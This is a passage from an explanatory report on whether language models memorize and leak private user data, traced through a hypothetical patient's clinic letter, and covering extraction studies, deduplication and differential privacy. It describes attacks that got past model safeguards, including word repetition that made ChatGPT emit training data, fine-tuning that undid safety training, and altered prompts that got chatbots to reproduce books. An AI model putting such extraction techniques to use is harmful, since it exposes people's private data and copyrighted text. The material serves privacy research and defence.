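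That difficulty is central to whether membership inference could serve as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that a convincing test needs a known false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate requires knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on the text, which usually means retraining it without that text. They consider canaries, watermarked data and extraction sounder evidence.

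Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, add that these tests often mistake an example that closely resembles a training example for the training example itself. They imagine a defendant using this weakness to discredit an auditor in court. A hospital sends many patients nearly the same letter, so a positive result for Calder's letter might mean only that another patient's letter was in the training data.

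A stranger cannot use membership inference to obtain Calder's letter, because the test requires the full text. Someone who already had the letter could at most learn that Calder or somebody else had probably shared it with the chatbot.

### How much text the weights can hold

Another approach is to measure how much information the weights could store in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorization as compression. A model has memorized a text to the extent that the text can be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it. To rule out ordinary knowledge of language, they trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits that a model can learn only by memorizing them.

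As the number of strings grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. The average was 3.51 when the models stored each weight in 16 bits and 3.83 when they used 32, so doubling the storage for each weight increased the amount memorized by only about 9%.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is best treated as a rough guide, because other methods give different results. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 in a test with random labels. For adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model), *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.0 in one case.

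Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits per token of training text, which is far too little to store the whole dataset, since a single random digit takes 3.3 bits.

The model still has room for many particular passages. A passage of 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary above takes 550 bits, so the weights could hold about 52 million of them, which together would make up less than 0.02% of the training text. The last eight digits of Calder's phone number take about 27 bits, the capacity of seven or eight weights. These estimates extrapolate from models with at most 20 million parameters and assume the weights store nothing else. Even so, they show that the small size of the weights is weak evidence that any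 one letter is missing from them.

Morris and colleagues offer a better reason for thinking so. When they trained models on a large amount of real text with all repeats removed, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. On average, then, the completion test detected no trace of text that appeared only once.

### Repetition, model size and the length of the cue

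Three factors strongly affect whether a model reproduces a passage. Carlini and colleagues measured their effects in 2022 by running the completion test on the GPT-Neo models. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so the percentages are much higher than for typical training text.

When model size increased tenfold, the share of passages that the model completed rose by 19 percentage points. Better guessing doesn't explain this, because GPT-2 models showed no such rise with size on the same passages.

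The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a cue of 50 tokens and 65% after a cue of 450. A longer cue reveals memorization that a short one misses because it narrows down which text the model should continue, though the weights stay the same. Calder, who had the whole letter, could therefore find more than a stranger who knew only her name.

The models rarely completed passages that had appeared only a few times in the training data, but did so much more often as the number of copies grew. The hospital's standard paragraphs in Calder's letter, which many patients might paste into a chatbot, are therefore at much greater risk of being recovered than her name and number.

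In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, one appearance of a document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token. Over 50 tokens that comes to 1.1, which makes the passage about three times as likely. If each token had a probability of 0.5 beforehand, recovering the passage would still take hundreds of trillions of attempts. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and for scientific papers the membership test began to detect most of the inserted documents at somewhere between four and eight copies. Individual documents varied widely, so some texts that appeared only once will have left a much stronger trace than others.

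The effect of a document also faded as training continued. Documents from roughly the first sixth of the run had about 21% of their peak effect left at the end. Post-training removed much less. After Banaei and colleagues put the model through the institute's full post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained.

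## What researchers have recovered from models, and how they checked it

Researchers have recovered web pages, novels and email addresses from language models. None of the studies described here recovered a real user's private chat from the weights of a model that a company offers to customers. In every case, the researchers had a copy of the text they were looking for or a large collection to search for matches, and a stranger looking for Calder's letter would have neither.

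### Web pages from ChatGPT

Early researchers did much of the checking by hand. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini used Google searches to help confirm that about 600 passages in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from its training data.

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) merged four public training datasets into a 9-terabyte substitute. They counted model output as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared word for word in that text.

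At first ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, seemed to have memorized very little. When the researchers prompted it with snippets of Wikipedia, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to matching passages, compared with at least 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chatbot training. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After several hundred repetitions it began producing unrelated text, a small part of which was training data. Queries costing $200 produced 27,171 different passages of training data, the longest of them from a website's terms of service. A smaller test of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced text from only 23 documents.

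OpenAI has since patched this weakness, but another method worked even better. OpenAI lets customers train some of its models further on their own examples, and the researchers used 1,000 examples to turn GPT-3.5 back into a model that simply continues text. Nearly 24% of its outputs then contained memorized passages that were not in those examples, as did about 20% of GPT-4's. Safety training had made memorized text harder to extract but had not removed it from the weights.

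An automated tool found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 (9.5%) of 15,309 outputs from the word-repeating test. The share with someone's private details was probably lower, because such tools make mistakes and many phone numbers on the web belong to businesses.

### Whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbot models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

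| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers tried randomly altered versions of the request, 258 for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose different settings for each one to get as much text as possible.

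Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, but Claude produced over 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. No model got past the first step with that novel or with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel old enough to be in the training data, so a failure doesn't show whether a model trained on a book.

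The models studied are now more than a year old. Famous novels are the easiest kind of text to recover because copies and quotations of them are all over the web. The study shows how much of a text one model can retain when that text appears many times in its training data. It is much weaker evidence that a model would retain a letter that one person pasted into a chatbot once.

### The rates that developers publish

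Google publishes memorization rates for Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Its researchers use the completion test and count both exact matches and approximate ones, which can differ from the original by up to 10%. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 memorized long passages at a much lower rate than Google's earlier models. On average, approximate memorization was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization, so a test for exact copies alone would have missed most of the memorized text.

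Google also ran a scanner for personal information over the Gemma outputs it had classified as memorized, and found none. That is reassuring because the scanner tends to flag too much. However, the scan covered only the passages Google sampled, and the result may not hold for Gemini, the chatbot that people talk to. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that memorization was detectable in every earlier Gemma model, though it fell over time. Google detected no memorization in VaultGemma, which it trained with differential privacy.

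Published estimates of the share of training sequences that can be extracted from language models range from 0.1% to 10%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cautions that these are averages, each for particular models, data and extraction methods. Rates for individual texts can differ greatly from the average. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), an open model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training document in 2.15% of attempts. The rate was 0.9% for passages that occurred only once in the training data and 48.5% for those that occurred at least ten times, though there were only 26 passages in the second group. The 0.9% figure is more relevant to Calder, though some of the passages reproduced may simply have been easy to predict.

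### Email addresses from Enron

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested whether later training on other data can make memorized personal details easier to extract. They took 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, which a US regulator made public while investigating the energy company. Because work addresses are often easy to guess, they excluded any that followed one of six common patterns, such as firstname.surname.

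The researchers also invented 100 Enron employees as decoys. They gave each one an address made from part of the invented name and a two-digit number, and checked that none of these addresses appeared in the emails. A model could therefore produce a decoy's address only by making it up.

The researchers tested three models whose developers had already trained them as assistants. They gave each model a person's name and asked for that person's email address, allowing ten attempts per question. Separately, they asked it to list Enron email addresses. They then used reinforcement learning to train each model on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, rewarding correct answers, and repeated both tests.

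| Model | Addresses recovered from names, out of 200, before and after | Real addresses listed without being given a name, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | from 31 to 74 | from 50 to 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | from 10 to 27 | from 5 to 65 |
| Qwen3-8B | from 1 to 10 | from 0 to 16 |

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models, the share of the 200 addresses recovered rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. The model refused the questions as often as before, so the rise was not due to greater willingness to answer. A company that checked only refusals and general ability before releasing such a model would have missed the change.

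Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the models were recalling addresses rather than inventing them, since recall of the decoys stayed at zero throughout training. They plot decoy recall for Qwen3-8B. For DeepSeek-V3.1, they instead report that the share of listed addresses that were real barely changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%.

The decoys are a less demanding test than they appear because they contain random two-digit numbers. Even a model that was very good at guessing ordinary addresses could not have guessed these reliably, and would have scored close to zero. Some real addresses may have been easier to guess, such as one built on a nickname, which the six patterns would not have caught. Decoys in the same style as the real addresses would have better distinguished guessing from recall.

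There are other reasons to be careful with the size of the increase. The "after" figures come from the point in training when recall was highest. The factual questions somewhat resembled the test, since one of the published examples asks for a named person's birthday. The study also covers only one type of personal detail from one much-copied collection. Still, guessing alone can't easily explain a rise from 31 addresses to 74. If a model had memorized Calder's phone number, later training that never involved her might make it easier to extract.

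### When the prompt gives the answer away

A model can complete a phone number that it has never seen if the prompt contains most of the digits. Suppose a web page gives a clinic's fax number as 020 7946 0019, and then its phone number as 020 7946 0018. A model that has read as far as the fax number needs to guess only the last digit. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that researchers have often mistaken this kind of completion for memorization. They measure how much of a detail s the prompt p already contains:

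overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by s and p / length of s

In the clinic example the overlap is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on personal details in 32 languages from the models' public training data. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The overlap between a detail and the text before it averaged 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers excluded cases with high overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

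When the overlap was high, the models also completed details that were not in their training data, which is good evidence that they were using the prompt. A model may still have memorized a number that it could also have guessed, and the test does not show whether it recalled the number or guessed it.

Luo and colleagues' findings conflict less with Zhang and Mireshghallah's than they seem to. Zhang and Mireshghallah's smallest model recovered only one address in 200 before the extra training, which fits the low rates that Luo and colleagues found in models of roughly that size. DeepSeek-V3.1 is about 50 times as large as the largest model in the multilingual study. Zhang and Mireshghallah also point out that a request for a list of addresses contains no clue to any particular one, though a model could still guess some from the names of well-known executives and the company's usual format.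 Luo and colleagues did not examine post-training, when user conversations might enter a model's training data.

In Calder's case, the strength of a test therefore depends on how much of her phone number is in the prompt. If someone typed "Ruth Calder's phone number is" and the model supplied all eleven digits, they could not have come from the prompt. Supplying only the last digit after being given the first ten would show very little, because the model could have guessed it.

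### Near misses and short matches

Chen and Shokri found that models partly memorize most of their training text, and tested whether someone could recover it. With Pythia 6.9B, greedy decoding reproduced 10.5% of ten-token endings exactly. Another 8.2% had one wrong token and 10.6% had two.

To correct the wrong tokens, Chen and Shokri compared Pythia with a much smaller model from the same family, which had probably memorized less. For example, the larger model might give "soon" a probability of 0.45 after "We will ring you", and "on" 0.40. Greedy decoding would pick "soon". If the smaller model gives "soon" 0.50 and "on" only 0.10, then "soon" is just a common continuation, while the larger model's higher probability for "on" suggests memorization. The method therefore picks "on", the word in Calder's letter.

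This method recovered an average of 9.1% of the endings with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. It also spoiled about 13% of the endings that the model would otherwise have got right, so someone who couldn't tell which endings were already right might have gained nothing overall. The method needs the probabilities of the likeliest tokens as well as the text, and Chen and Shokri tested it only on open models. Partly memorized text can therefore sometimes be recovered, but doing so is difficult even with the true beginning of each passage.

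A model can also guess a ten-token ending without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B. The model completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia entries in its training data, and about 1.8% from comparable entries that were not in its training data. On that basis, about 24% of the apparent recoveries were predictable text. Some of the perfect endings that Chen and Shokri counted were probably predictable too.

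*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study from earlier in 2026, for a related mistake that could soon affect court cases. The study reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training, and people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about citing it.

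That study counted any match of five or more consecutive words and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts, so they already contained many of the same words. In Cooper's hypothetical example, the prompt mentions Frodo, Sam and a night-time trip down to the marsh. If the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book has the same words, the study would count them as memorized.

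Cooper notes that the study reported coverage of 20–51% for 24 book-model combinations in which no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. The study also did not test books published after the models were trained, a comparison that would have shown how high coverage can go without any memorization. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real extraction, and thinks it plausible that further training can reveal a great deal of memorized text.

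Cooper co-authored the ChatGPT and book studies, which used stricter standards, and so is not neutral. But the objection is convincing because it is based on how the score works, which anyone can check in the study's published code. With a five-word threshold, the phrase "Thank you for attending clinic" in Calder's letter would count as evidence that the model had memorized the letter.

### Telling a recalled letter from an invented one

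Suppose a stranger downloads a model's weights and generates a million clinic letters. One is addressed to Ruth Calder, gives a phone number and mentions early kidney disease. Language models are good at inventing realistic letters, so without a list of real patients, the stranger may not be able to tell whether the model memorized this one or made it up.

The studies suggest that such a letter would be hard to judge by reading it. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events, but no passage matched the novel closely enough to count as extracted. A reader without the book could easily have taken these scenes for the original. Luo and colleagues asked their largest model for lists of email addresses and phone numbers, and only about 0.3% of those it produced were real. DeepSeek-V3.1 did far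 better with Enron, but about 18 of the roughly 101 addresses in its final list were false. Zhang and Mireshghallah could identify the false ones only because they had the emails.

The stranger could learn more from the probabilities the model assigns, which anyone with the weights can calculate. If the model is making up the last eight digits of a phone number, it will usually give every possible digit a similar probability, so the chance of any particular ending is about one in 100 million. If it instead gives each of the eight digits in an ending a probability of 0.99, the chance of that ending is about 92%, and the model has almost certainly learned the number. The number might still belong to the hospital's switchboard and appear on thousands of web pages. The diagnosis is harder to judge, because "early kidney disease" is a likely phrase in any letter from a kidney clinic.

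The stranger could check the diagnosis by putting 100 invented names into the same letter and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to kidney disease for each name. If the probability is far higher for Ruth Calder than for any of the invented names, her name and the disease probably appeared together in the training data. If it is about the same for "Ruth Caldwell" as for "Ruth Calder", the letter reveals nothing about Calder.

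A comparison model could rule out some other explanations. If a similar model that was not trained on user chats assigns the letter the same probability, the letter is either generic or based on something public. If only the model being tested assigns it a high probability, a chat becomes a more plausible source. But an outsider would rarely have a similar enough model, which is also the difficulty with membership inference.

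Calder herself is in a much better position because she has the letter. Cooper and colleagues describe a test that she could use if the weights were public. She would need N similar letters that the model could not have trained on, perhaps ones the same clinic wrote after the training data ended. She would then calculate how probable the model finds the ending of each letter given its beginning, and compare hers with the rest:

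p = (1 + number of comparison letters that score at least as high as hers) / (N + 1)

With 99 comparison letters, all scoring lower than Calder's, p would be 1/100. If she had decided in advance to accept a 1% risk of a false alarm, she could say that the model had memorized her letter or a near copy of it. This works only if the other letters are comparable. If the clinic had changed its standard wording since her letter, the old wording alone could give hers the highest score.

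A high p would not show that the model had forgotten the letter or never seen it, because the model might still have memorized it in a way this test does not detect.

The stranger can't use this test as it stands. Calder would choose her letter because it is hers, but the stranger's letter came from the model, which tends to produce text to which it assigns high probability. The letter would therefore score well against ordinary letters even if the model had invented it. A fair comparison would need invented letters that the model had produced in the same way, and the stranger can't tell which of the model's letters are invented.

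The test also shows that a model can memorize text that no one could realistically extract, although people often treat memorization and extractability as the same thing. Cooper and colleagues applied it to 50-token passages from books and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need about three billion years to produce the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if there is valid evidence of memorization and someone could almost certainly generate the text in a realistic number of attempts. A model could meet the memorization threshold for Calder's letter without any practical risk that a stranger would ever see it.

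### Why nobody has found a private chat

The experiments closest to recovering user conversations used public data. Researchers in the task-bot study trained their own model on a published collection of dialogues, and Barbero and colleagues recovered post-training examples that the developers had released. The Enron emails were once private but have been public for many years. Iruda, a Korean chatbot built from people's private messages, is covered in the later discussion of orders to delete models.

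Most of these studies could not have recognised a user's chat in a model's output, so their failure to find one is limited evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with public text, so they would have found no match for a letter like Calder's and would have counted it as ordinary generated text. They describe their totals as a lower bound for this reason.

Even a convincing match would leave the source uncertain. Calder might have posted the same letter on a patients' forum, or the hospital might have published it by mistake. To show that the text came from her chat, someone would have to find the conversation in the company's training data and check that the letter did not appear there in any other form. Only the company could readily do that, because it holds the logs, training data and weights.

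## Removing duplicates before training

Repetition makes memorization much more likely, so developers remove exact and near duplicates from the text before training, a step called deduplication. What counts as a duplicate depends on the method, and methods that work well on web pages can miss much of the repetition in one person's chats.

### How software finds copies

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, but changing even a comma almost always produces a different one. The software computes a code for each document and drops any whose code matches an earlier one. If Calder pasted her letter into two chats but typed "please" in only one, the codes would differ and both chats would stay.

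Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used a second method to find repeated passages inside otherwise different documents. The software joins all the documents into one long string and builds a suffix array, an alphabetical list of the text from every starting point to the end of the string. For "banana", the list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.

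Passages that begin the same way end up next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours, which shows that "ana" occurs twice. The software only has to compare each entry with the next. Where two neighbours begin with the same 50 tokens, it deletes that passage from one of the two documents. For C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages, building the array took less than 12 hours on one large machine.

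Small differences scattered through a text can defeat both methods. For such near-copies, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, an older technique for estimating how similar two documents are. The software breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity J of two documents is

J = number of runs in both documents / number of different runs in either

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long. Instead, the software applies 9,000 hash functions to each document's runs and keeps the smallest result from each function. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result for a given function is J, because every run in either document is equally likely to produce it. The software then splits the 9,000 results into 450 groups of 20, and examines a pair more closely only if all 20 results match in at least one group. The chance of that is

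P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

If two documents have a Jaccard similarity (the share of their distinct word sequences that appear in both) of 0.8, the software has about a 99.5% chance of flagging them as possible duplicates. That chance falls to 30% at a similarity of 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. The software then counts the token edits needed to turn one flagged document into the other, and treats the pair as duplicates if they are more than 80% alike by that measure.

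Suppose Calder's hospital sends the same 200-word letter to many patients, changing only the name, phone number and diagnosis, and several of them paste it into a chatbot. Any two of these letters would have a J above 0.8, so MinHash would probably leave just one patient's letter in the dataset. The suffix array method would delete the long standard paragraphs from all but one of the letters, but leave the names, numbers and diagnoses in every letter because they differ.

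### How much deduplication reduces copying

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on C4 and two on deduplicated versions of C4. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. After one pass through the training data, these tokens made up 1.93% of the original model's output, compared with 0.19% after deduplication with MinHash and 0.14% after deduplication with the suffix array. Deduplication did not generally make the models worse at predicting new text, so developers have little reason to skip it.

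*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that how often a model reproduces a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in the training data. A passage that appeared ten times was reproduced about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one that appeared once. Cutting ten copies to one should therefore reduce the risk by much more than a factor of ten.

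Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million texts from each of two models that Lee's team had trained. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character training passages. The model trained on deduplicated data reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Training on the same data repeatedly can undo some of the benefit of removing duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues compared different stages of one model's training and found that the model reproduced about three times as much text after twice as many passes through the data, both for passages with many copies and for those with few.

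These models were small by current standards. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, based on the design of Meta's Llama 3. They started with deduplicated web pages and inserted each extra text between 0 and 256 times. Because they chose the number of copies at random, differences between the texts can't easily explain the results.

Some of the inserted texts were artificial biographies with details such as birthdays and email addresses. In the largest model, the best membership test had an AUC of 0.57 (0.5 is guessing) for biographies inserted once. The AUC rose to 0.69 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.00 for 64.

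Dataset size also mattered, since the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. Calder's chats might therefore carry more risk in a small post-training dataset than in a much larger pre-training one, although Wei and colleagues tested only pre-training.

### Near-copies also add up

Removing exact copies leaves altered ones, which also strengthen memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them into the training data of four small open models. They worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect on a membership test. With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, each altered copy was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 exact copies. Even with half the tokens replaced, it was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19.

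Changing a few tokens is enough to get a duplicate past a search for 50-token matches. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten copies of each passage and changed four tokens in all but one. The AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for a passage inserted once. Spacing the four changes evenly gave similar results and left the copies with no shared run long enough for the software to remove.

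Such near-copies are common in real training data. The 2026 study examined SlimPajama, a large public dataset that its developers had already deduplicated by document. On average, a passage with 1,000 exact copies in the dataset had another 3,000 copies that differed by at most ten token edits.

The effect of repeating the same facts in different words is less clear. Shilov and colleagues found that shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. But when Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of each biography, the models could still supply the person's details. Given only the name as a cue, the 8-billion-weight model trained on many versions did better than one trained on identical copies.

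These results are compatible because Shilov's team measured memory for exact wording and Wei's team measured it for facts. An email address stays the same even when the sentence around it changes. If Calder described her kidney disease in many chats, with different wording each time, a model might learn to connect her name with the disease without memorizing any one chat.

### Where repetition in chats comes from

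The amount of duplication in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's models, depends on how duplicates are defined. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, first removed identical conversations. They then kept the English ones and removed any whose opening message contained a seven-word phrase that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, manually reviewed the most frequent seven-word phrases to find pasted templates, and removed the near-duplicates.

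| Team | What they removed | Conversations before | Conversations after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Identical conversations, all languages | 837,989 | 826,319 | 1.4% |
| Naous and colleagues | Near-duplicates, English only | 478,498 | 384,336 | 19.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | Openings with a common phrase, English only | 474,405 | 301,396 | 36.5% |

The last figure probably overstates the duplication, because the filter removed every conversation with a common phrase instead of keeping one copy, and unrelated chats can open with the same seven words. In a larger version of WildChat, exact matching removed 10.3% of conversations, and the phrase filter later removed 75.6% of the remaining English ones. People who chat through a site that collects data for researchers may also paste more templates than ordinary ChatGPT users.

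One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. Repetition on that scale wastes training effort, but a template shared so widely reveals little about any one user. Repetition within Calder's own chats is a greater risk to her.

Regenerating an answer can create repeated text in the training data. Suppose Calder presses the button for a new answer, and the company keeps both versions of the chat as training examples. Each contains the same 200-word letter followed by a different 300-word reply. If the replies share no five-word run, the Jaccard similarity (J) of the two conversations is only about 0.25, and MinHash would almost certainly keep both. The suffix array would find the repeated letter because the letter is longer than the 50-token threshold.

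Developers can also create copies when they turn chats into training examples. Naous and colleagues split each conversation with K user messages into K + 1 examples, and every example after the first included the conversation so far. If Calder sent five messages, starting with the letter, the letter would be in all six examples. A developer that computed the loss on everything in each example would train the model to predict the letter six times. If the loss covered only the newest message, the model would be trained to predict the letter once, and the letter would be context in the other five examples. Deduplicating the chats before the split would not remove these copies, because the split creates them.

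Suh and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping each conversation as a single example. But both teams were building models that imitate users, so they trained on the users' messages, which developers of assistants often mask. A company that built such a model from its own logs would train it directly on the messages that contain Calder's phone number.

Repetition also builds up when a user gives the same background in many chats, which they may do indirectly. Wei and colleagues inserted public dialogues into training data. Each speaker in the dialogues had played a character based on a short description, and the researchers gave the speakers random usernames. They then asked the models to match a description to one of ten usernames. In the best case, the 8-billion-weight model chose correctly 34% of the time for dialogues inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. The models did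 little better than chance when given a username and asked to identify the description.

### What deduplication misses

Suppose Calder ends twenty chats on different subjects with "Ruth Calder, 020 7946 0018". Two of these chats, each 300 words long, might share only one of their 591 distinct five-word runs, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.002. Hashing and MinHash would therefore keep all twenty chats, and the suffix array method would not remove the signature because it is too short.

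Lowering the 50-token threshold enough to catch a repeated phone number would also delete a lot of ordinary language. Lee and colleagues found that repeated runs of under ten tokens were common and accounted for about 90% of the tokens in their data. A developer could instead search specifically for phone numbers, or count how often the same details recur across one user's chats. It would have to do that count before detaching the chats from the user's account.

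Twenty repetitions could be enough for a model to reproduce a detail. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-weight model most of a biography, it could supply the missing detail almost every time after training on only 16 copies, at least with the smaller dataset. It did much worse when given only the name. The copies were identical and contained the whole biography, so the result is only a rough guide to whether a model would reproduce a phone number repeated at the end of unrelated chats.

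Deduplication also seems to work least well on the most repeated text, which models are most likely to memorize. Carlini and colleagues found that it reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not of those with more. They suspect the software missed some copies, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes is imperfect.

Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of Calder's letter. Kandpal and colleagues found that models very rarely reproduced passages that appeared only once, but the deduplicated model still copied 68,090 passages. Each should have appeared only once in its training data, although some probably had near-copies. Copied passages were also almost as easy to recognise after deduplication. A test that compared the model with a reference model separated them from newly written ones with an AUC of 0.87, against 0.88 without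 deduplication.

A model can also learn a fact from a single appearance. On three of the test sets that Wei and colleagues inserted, models trained on the smaller dataset answered more questions correctly after seeing each question and its answer once. Calder's letter is a medical record, and Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not sufficient for data such as medical records and bank passwords, which they say developers should never use for training.

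## Differential privacy: limiting what one record or one user can change

Deduplication leaves one copy of Calder's letter in the training data, and differential privacy limits how much that copy can change the trained model. The limit is a mathematical guarantee, so it holds against any extraction method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

### The definition

Training involves chance, for example in which texts go into which batch, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record, such as Calder's letter. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

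Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, including the letter can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, 7.4 if ε is 2, and 22,000 if ε is 10, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

The allowance, δ, has to be tiny. Vadhan (2017) explains why in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, using a deliberately bad procedure that, half the time, picks one person at random and publishes their full record. With a million people in the dataset, this procedure would satisfy the definition with a δ of just one in two million.

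### Clipping, noise and accounting

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adapts ordinary training to meet this definition. The method limits each record's influence at every step of training. Adding noise to the finished weights would be simpler, but nobody can calculate precisely how those weights depend on one record, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model.

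At each step, the software draws a random batch in which every example has the same small chance of being included. It then computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. The gradient g is the list of the values ∂L/∂w for every weight. Next, the software clips any gradient whose length ‖g‖ exceeds a fixed limit C:

g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

Suppose C is 1. If Calder's letter produces a gradient of length 8, the software divides that gradient by 8. A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. The letter can therefore change the batch's total by at most C, however surprising it is.

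The software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights:

w ← w − η · (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

Here B is the expected number of examples in a batch. The noise for each weight is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, and the developer chooses σ. Thousands of clinic letters push the weights towards the same general pattern, and their combined push stands out from the noise. Only one letter pushes the weights towards Calder's phone number, and the noise largely hides that push.

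Each step still reveals a little about the data, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. Abadi and colleagues invented a better way to do this. In one example, training takes 10,000 steps, each using about 1% of the data, with σ at 4 and δ at one in 100,000. The best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34, while theirs gave 1.26 for the same training and noise because it used a better proof. A published ε is therefore a proven upper limit, and the true privacy loss may be smaller.

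### The chance of revealing a secret

Suppose Calder's letter also contains a random six-digit code for the hospital's patient website, and the code appears nowhere else in the training data. A stranger downloads the weights, studies them in any way they like, and makes one guess at the code.

Vadhan proves that anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the data, has the same guarantee. The stranger's guess is computed from the weights, so the definition applies to it directly. Let S be the outcome in which the guess is right, and let p be the chance of that outcome if the model had trained without the letter. Then

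chance with the letter ≤ e^ε · p + δ

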